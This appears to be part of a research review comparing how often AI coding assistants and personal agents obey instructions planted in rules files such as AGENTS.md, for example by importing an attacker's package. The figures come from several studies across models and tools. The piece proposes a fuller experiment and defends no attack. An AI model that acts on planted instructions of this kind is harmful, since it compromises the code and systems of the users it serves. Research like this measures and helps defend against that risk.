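One experiment ran the same model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, in six tools. Averaged over the five target packages, the assistant imported the attacker's package in 60% of tasks in OpenCode, 69% in Kilo Code, 75% in Cline, 78% in Aider, 94% in OpenHands and 96% in Pi Coding Agent. For numpy alone, the same planted text produced a much wider range, from 16% in OpenCode to 95% in Aider.

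Pi had a slightly higher rate than OpenHands, even though the tuning might have favoured OpenHands and the search did not use Pi. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between tools to each tool's system prompt and to how it arranges the prompt, the request, the rules file and the project's code. The position of the planted text inside the rules file seems to matter less. In a separate test with OpenCode and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the import rate was 83% with the text at the start of the file, 74% in the middle and 77% at the end.

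Across twelve models, all run in OpenHands, the average import rate ranged from 35% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to 98% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. That 62-point range is much wider than the 36-point range between tools, though a good part of the extra width comes from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which is very small. Without it, the lowest rate is 58%.

Two of these models also appear in both OpenHands and OpenCode, which gives a second two-by-two comparison that the paper doesn't draw out:

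| Model | In OpenHands | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 94% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 83% |

Moving from OpenHands to OpenCode lowered Qwen's rate by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 15. The two models' rates differed by 4 points in OpenHands and 22 in OpenCode. Both models obeyed nearly every time in OpenHands, so their rates could hardly differ there.

The figure for Qwen3-Coder 30B in OpenHands with numpy as the target is doubtful, because the paper gives it as 81.8% in two tables and 24.7% in a third. The figures for the other four packages agree across the tables. Without numpy, the rates are 97% and 98% in OpenHands and 71% and 84% in OpenCode, so the pattern holds.

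### Whether more capable models obey more

Wang and colleagues conclude from the twelve models that, within one tool, more capable models are easier to attack. They define capability as the share of tasks that an assistant solves correctly when there is no attack. They argue that stronger models follow instructions more faithfully, including those in rules files, and so follow the planted ones too.

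Larger models tended to have higher import rates. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had the lowest rate, while Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash were both above 95%. Among the ten models whose size is public, the rank correlation between size and import rate is about 0.56, although size is only a rough stand-in for capability.

The strongest models fit poorly with the idea that more capable models import the package more often. GPT-5.5 imported it in 76% of tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex in 73%, the eighth and ninth highest rates of the twelve models. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 imported it in 87%, though it is very unlikely to be the more capable programmer. Wang and colleagues plot the relationship but don't state its strength in their text.

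The smallest model's 35% rate isn't a clean measure of capability either, because the planted text had been tuned for a different model. Tuning it for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B itself raised the rate to 58%. The remaining failures look more like a weak model missing one instruction among nearly 14,000 tokens of input than like resistance.

A model needs some skill to obey a planted instruction at all, so obedience rises with capability among weak models. Past that point, what the vendor trained the model to distrust probably matters more than capability. In the replay of real GitHub attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed 19% and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none, though both had the same prompts and imitation tools.

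Wang and colleagues ran six tools on the same model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and found almost no correlation (r = −0.19) between how many tasks an assistant solved and how often it imported the attacker's package. They take this as evidence that a tool's design affects its vulnerability independently of its capability. With only six tools, however, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to +0.74, so the test was too small to show whether the two are related. The next study found a strong relationship.

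### Four models in four personal assistants

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, crossed more models with more tools, but mostly tested persistent personal assistants such as OpenClaw rather than coding assistants. The personal assistants handle email, documents and websites for their user and keep instructions, memories and skills between sessions. In one set of 150 cases, the planted text was already in the assistant's own files, such as AGENTS.md, and the test was whether the assistant would act on it during an ordinary task. A developer with a poisoned rules file is in much the same situation.

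| Tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 44.7% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 90.7% |
| Nanobot | 51.3% | 62.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 21.3% | 30.0% | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| SeClaw | 6.7% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

A standard calculation attributes about 79% of the variation among these sixteen rates to the tool, 15% to the model and 6% to particular pairings of the two. The tool therefore appears to matter much more than the model.

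But the split depends heavily on which tools are tested. ZeroClaw and SeClaw are security-oriented products. If only OpenClaw and Nanobot are compared, the tools average 69% and 74%, while the models range from 48% for GPT-5.4 to 91% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model therefore matters more than the tool when only ordinary tools are compared, but including a hardened tool reverses this.

The hardening also had a price. SeClaw completed the user's own task in 50% of these cases on average, against 73% for OpenClaw.

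The way Li and colleagues selected their cases probably raised DeepSeek's rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the cases, and the team kept only those in which the attack worked in a trial with that model in OpenClaw. The selection may also have raised OpenClaw's rates, but it can't easily explain Nanobot's equally high rates, since the trial didn't use Nanobot.

### The same Claude model inside and outside Claude Code

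Li and colleagues also ran Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the same models they had used in the personal assistants. Comparing the results can help show whether Claude Code's low rates come from the Claude model.

With the planted text already in place, Sonnet 4.5 obeyed in 21.7% of cases in Claude Code and 69.3% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 obeyed in 65.0% of cases in Codex and 44.7% in OpenClaw. Compared with OpenClaw, Claude Code had a much lower rate with Sonnet 4.5, and Codex had a higher rate with GPT-5.4.

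The comparison isn't quite even, because Codex and Claude Code were probably tested on only 60 cases. Their published rates are all multiples of one-sixtieth, whereas the other tools' rates fit 150 cases. The two coding tools may not have counterparts for some of the personal assistants' files. If the attacks in those 60 cases were harder to pull off, Claude Code would look more resistant than it is.

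That alone can't explain the gap, though. In OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.5 did not obey in 46 of the 150 cases. Even if all 46 were among the 60, it would have obeyed in the other 14, and Claude Code obeyed in only 13. Unless chance made a large difference between runs, something about Claude Code lowered the rate.

Claude Code may have obeyed fewer attacks than OpenClaw because it completed fewer tasks, rather than because it was better at detecting attacks. It completed the user's task in 50.0% of these cases, while OpenClaw, running the same model, did so in 81.3%. Codex, which obeyed more attacks than OpenClaw, also completed more tasks (81.7% against 52.7%). The correlation between tasks completed and attacks obeyed was 0.94 across the six tools that ran GPT-5.4 and 0.90 across the six that ran Sonnet 4.5. Six tools is a small sample, but correlations this strong are unlikely to be due to chance.

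This is the opposite of the −0.19 that Wang and colleagues reported. Some of Li and colleagues' tools deliberately restrict what the model can do, which would reduce both legitimate work and successful attacks, whereas none of the tools in the package study was built that way. OpenCode's low attack rate in Zhu and colleagues' tests fits this explanation, since it also finished fewer tasks. A tool that lets the model do more will often let planted instructions have more effect, so a low attack rate is best read alongside the completion rate.

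The benchmark also includes 30 ordinary injection cases, in which the attack is in outside material and has to work within a single session. If two assistants, such as Codex and Claude Code, had rates near 50%, 30 cases each would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 36 percentage points or more, by the formula used earlier for the number of runs.

### Which of these figures can be compared

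The table sorts the main comparisons by what changed between the two rates.

| Comparison | Source | Rates | What changed | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor and in Copilot | *Your AI, My Shell* | 69%, 52% | Tool | Yes, for mid-2025 versions |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex and in OpenCode | Zhu and colleagues | 23%, 8% | Tool | Yes, but for planted code |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Codex | Zhu and colleagues | 23%, 23% | Model | Yes, but for planted code |
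| DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | Wang and colleagues | 98%, 76% | Model | Yes, apart from the doubtful numpy figures |
| Sonnet 4.5 in OpenClaw and in Claude Code | Li and colleagues | 69%, 22% | Tool, and probably the cases | Partly |
| Cursor (Auto) and Claude Code | Wang and colleagues | 84%, 44% | Tool and model | As products only |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Zhu and colleagues | 23%, 7% | Tool and model | As products only, and with the missing task results |
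| Cursor (Auto) in 2025 and in 2026 | *Your AI, My Shell*; Wang and colleagues | 83%, 84% | Request, wording, measure, version and probably model | No |

In the last row, two studies a year apart both put Cursor's Auto setting at about 84%. This match is a coincidence, not evidence that nothing had improved, because *Your AI, My Shell* counted terminal commands and Wang and colleagues counted package imports.

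Some of the 40-point gap between Cursor and Claude Code may come from what each assistant does after a failed import, such as installing the missing package or giving up on it, rather than from how readily it obeys malicious instructions. In many of the failed attacks on Claude Code, an import crashed and the assistant recovered. Wang and colleagues didn't publish a similar breakdown for Cursor.

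### The experiment that would settle it

The most useful missing result is how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeys the same planted text in a tool other than Claude Code. Wang and colleagues already ran OpenAI's models in OpenHands through OpenAI's API, so running Sonnet there would probably have been easy. If Sonnet imported the attacker's package in 44% of tasks in OpenHands, as it did in Claude Code, the model would explain the low rate, whereas a rate of 90% would mean the tool does.

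A full experiment would run all sixteen pairings of, say, four models and four tools on the same tasks. Li and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code only with the models that each supports natively, so their coding results don't cover every pairing. An open tool that accepts every model, such as OpenCode, gets around part of this restriction. Sonnet could run in Claude Code and OpenCode, and GPT-5.5 in Codex and OpenCode, with OpenCode as the common reference.

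The results would then fit a simple model. Let p be the compliance rate for model m in tool t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + a(m) + b(t) + c(m, t)

Here μ is the overall level, a(m) is the model's effect in every tool, b(t) is the tool's effect with every model, and c(m, t) is the additional effect of a particular pairing. If models set the rate, b and c will be close to zero. The reversal between Cursor and Copilot in 2025 suggests that c is not close to zero.

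Measuring c takes more runs than measuring a or b. For two models in two tools with rates near 50%, detecting an average difference of 20 points between the tools takes about 49 runs per pairing. Detecting that the difference between the tools is itself 20 points larger for one model than for the other takes

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 0.20² = 196

runs per pairing. Sixteen pairings would need about 3,100 runs, slightly more than the 2,826 in *Your AI, My Shell*.

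Planted text tuned against one pairing of model and tool puts that pairing at an unfair disadvantage, so the researchers should either write the text by hand or tune it separately for each pairing. They should also record how each tool delivers the rules file, because one tool may put it in the system prompt and another in a user message, and that choice is part of what the experiment is meant to measure. A further set of runs could keep the tool the same and change only where it puts the file.

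Each pairing of model and tool needs a count of completed tasks, along with the control runs and the record of refusals and warnings that a test of wording needs. Without that count, a tool that breaks half the developer's work would look secure.
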